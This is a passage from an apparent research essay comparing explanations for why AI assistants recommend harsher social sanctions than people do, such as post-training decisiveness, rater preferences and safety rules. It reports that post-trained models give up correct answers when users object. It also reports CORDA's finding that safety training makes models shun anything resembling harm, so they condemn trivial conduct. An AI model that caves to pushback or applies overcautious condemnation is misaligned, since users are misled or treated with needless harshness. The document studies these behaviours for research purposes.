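| Safety rules that favor condemnation | About as harsh as people | Condemns more openly | Conduct that resembles what the rules forbid |

Some evidence suggests that post-training makes models more decisive. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) found this in five families of open models, although the post-trained models also gave up their answers more readily when a user objected. But decisive answers aren't always harsh. Suppose 60 percent of people would leave a wrongdoer alone, and training raises the odds of each answer to the fifth power. The trained model would then recommend leaving the person alone 88 percent of the time. In NormReact, people mostly expected strangers to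 do nothing, but models still predicted too many sanctions.

Raters might instead reward advice to do something, because "leave it alone" seems unhelpful. That would explain the extra confrontation better, but it would also make assistants too eager to recommend action when nobody has done anything wrong, such as when a friend forgets to reply to a message. The preference for inaction in Cheung and colleagues' experiments counts against this idea, though choosing between two harmful options is a different task from advising someone about a colleague.

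Safety rules fit the overall pattern of results somewhat better, since a developer might want an assistant to condemn wrongs openly but avoid recommending severe sanctions. But safety rules are unlikely to mention many of the acts in NormReact, such as wearing a brother's underwear, so models would have to generalize condemnation from serious conduct to trivial conduct.

Safety training could itself make models harsh. *CORDA* (2026) argues that it may teach them to avoid anything that looks like harm rather than weigh each case. In its dilemmas, giving models an explicit order of priorities didn't correct their verdicts in 14 to 27 percent of cases, depending on the model. Harshness from such a habit should persist when a user explains that the act was trivial and everyone has forgiven it, whereas harshness learned from forum threads should fade once the prompt stops sounding like a forum.

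None of these studies compared the punishments recommended by a base model and its assistant, so the three explanations haven't been tested against one another. The closest result is from Gemma 4 12B, whose base version showed no more suspicion of malice than its assistant did. This doesn't support the idea that pretraining makes models harsh and post-training hides that harshness, but the result is about judgments of motive rather than penalties.

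The causes could also work together. Suppose people condemn Peter half the time, and outrage in the corpus raises a base model's rate to 55 percent. Many small studies would miss a difference of five points. If post-training then makes the model more decisive by raising the odds of condemnation to the fifth power, the assistant condemns Peter 73 percent of the time. Researchers who saw a nearly normal base model and a harsh assistant would blame post-training. But without the surplus of outrage in the corpus, the same post-training would have left the rate at 50 percent.
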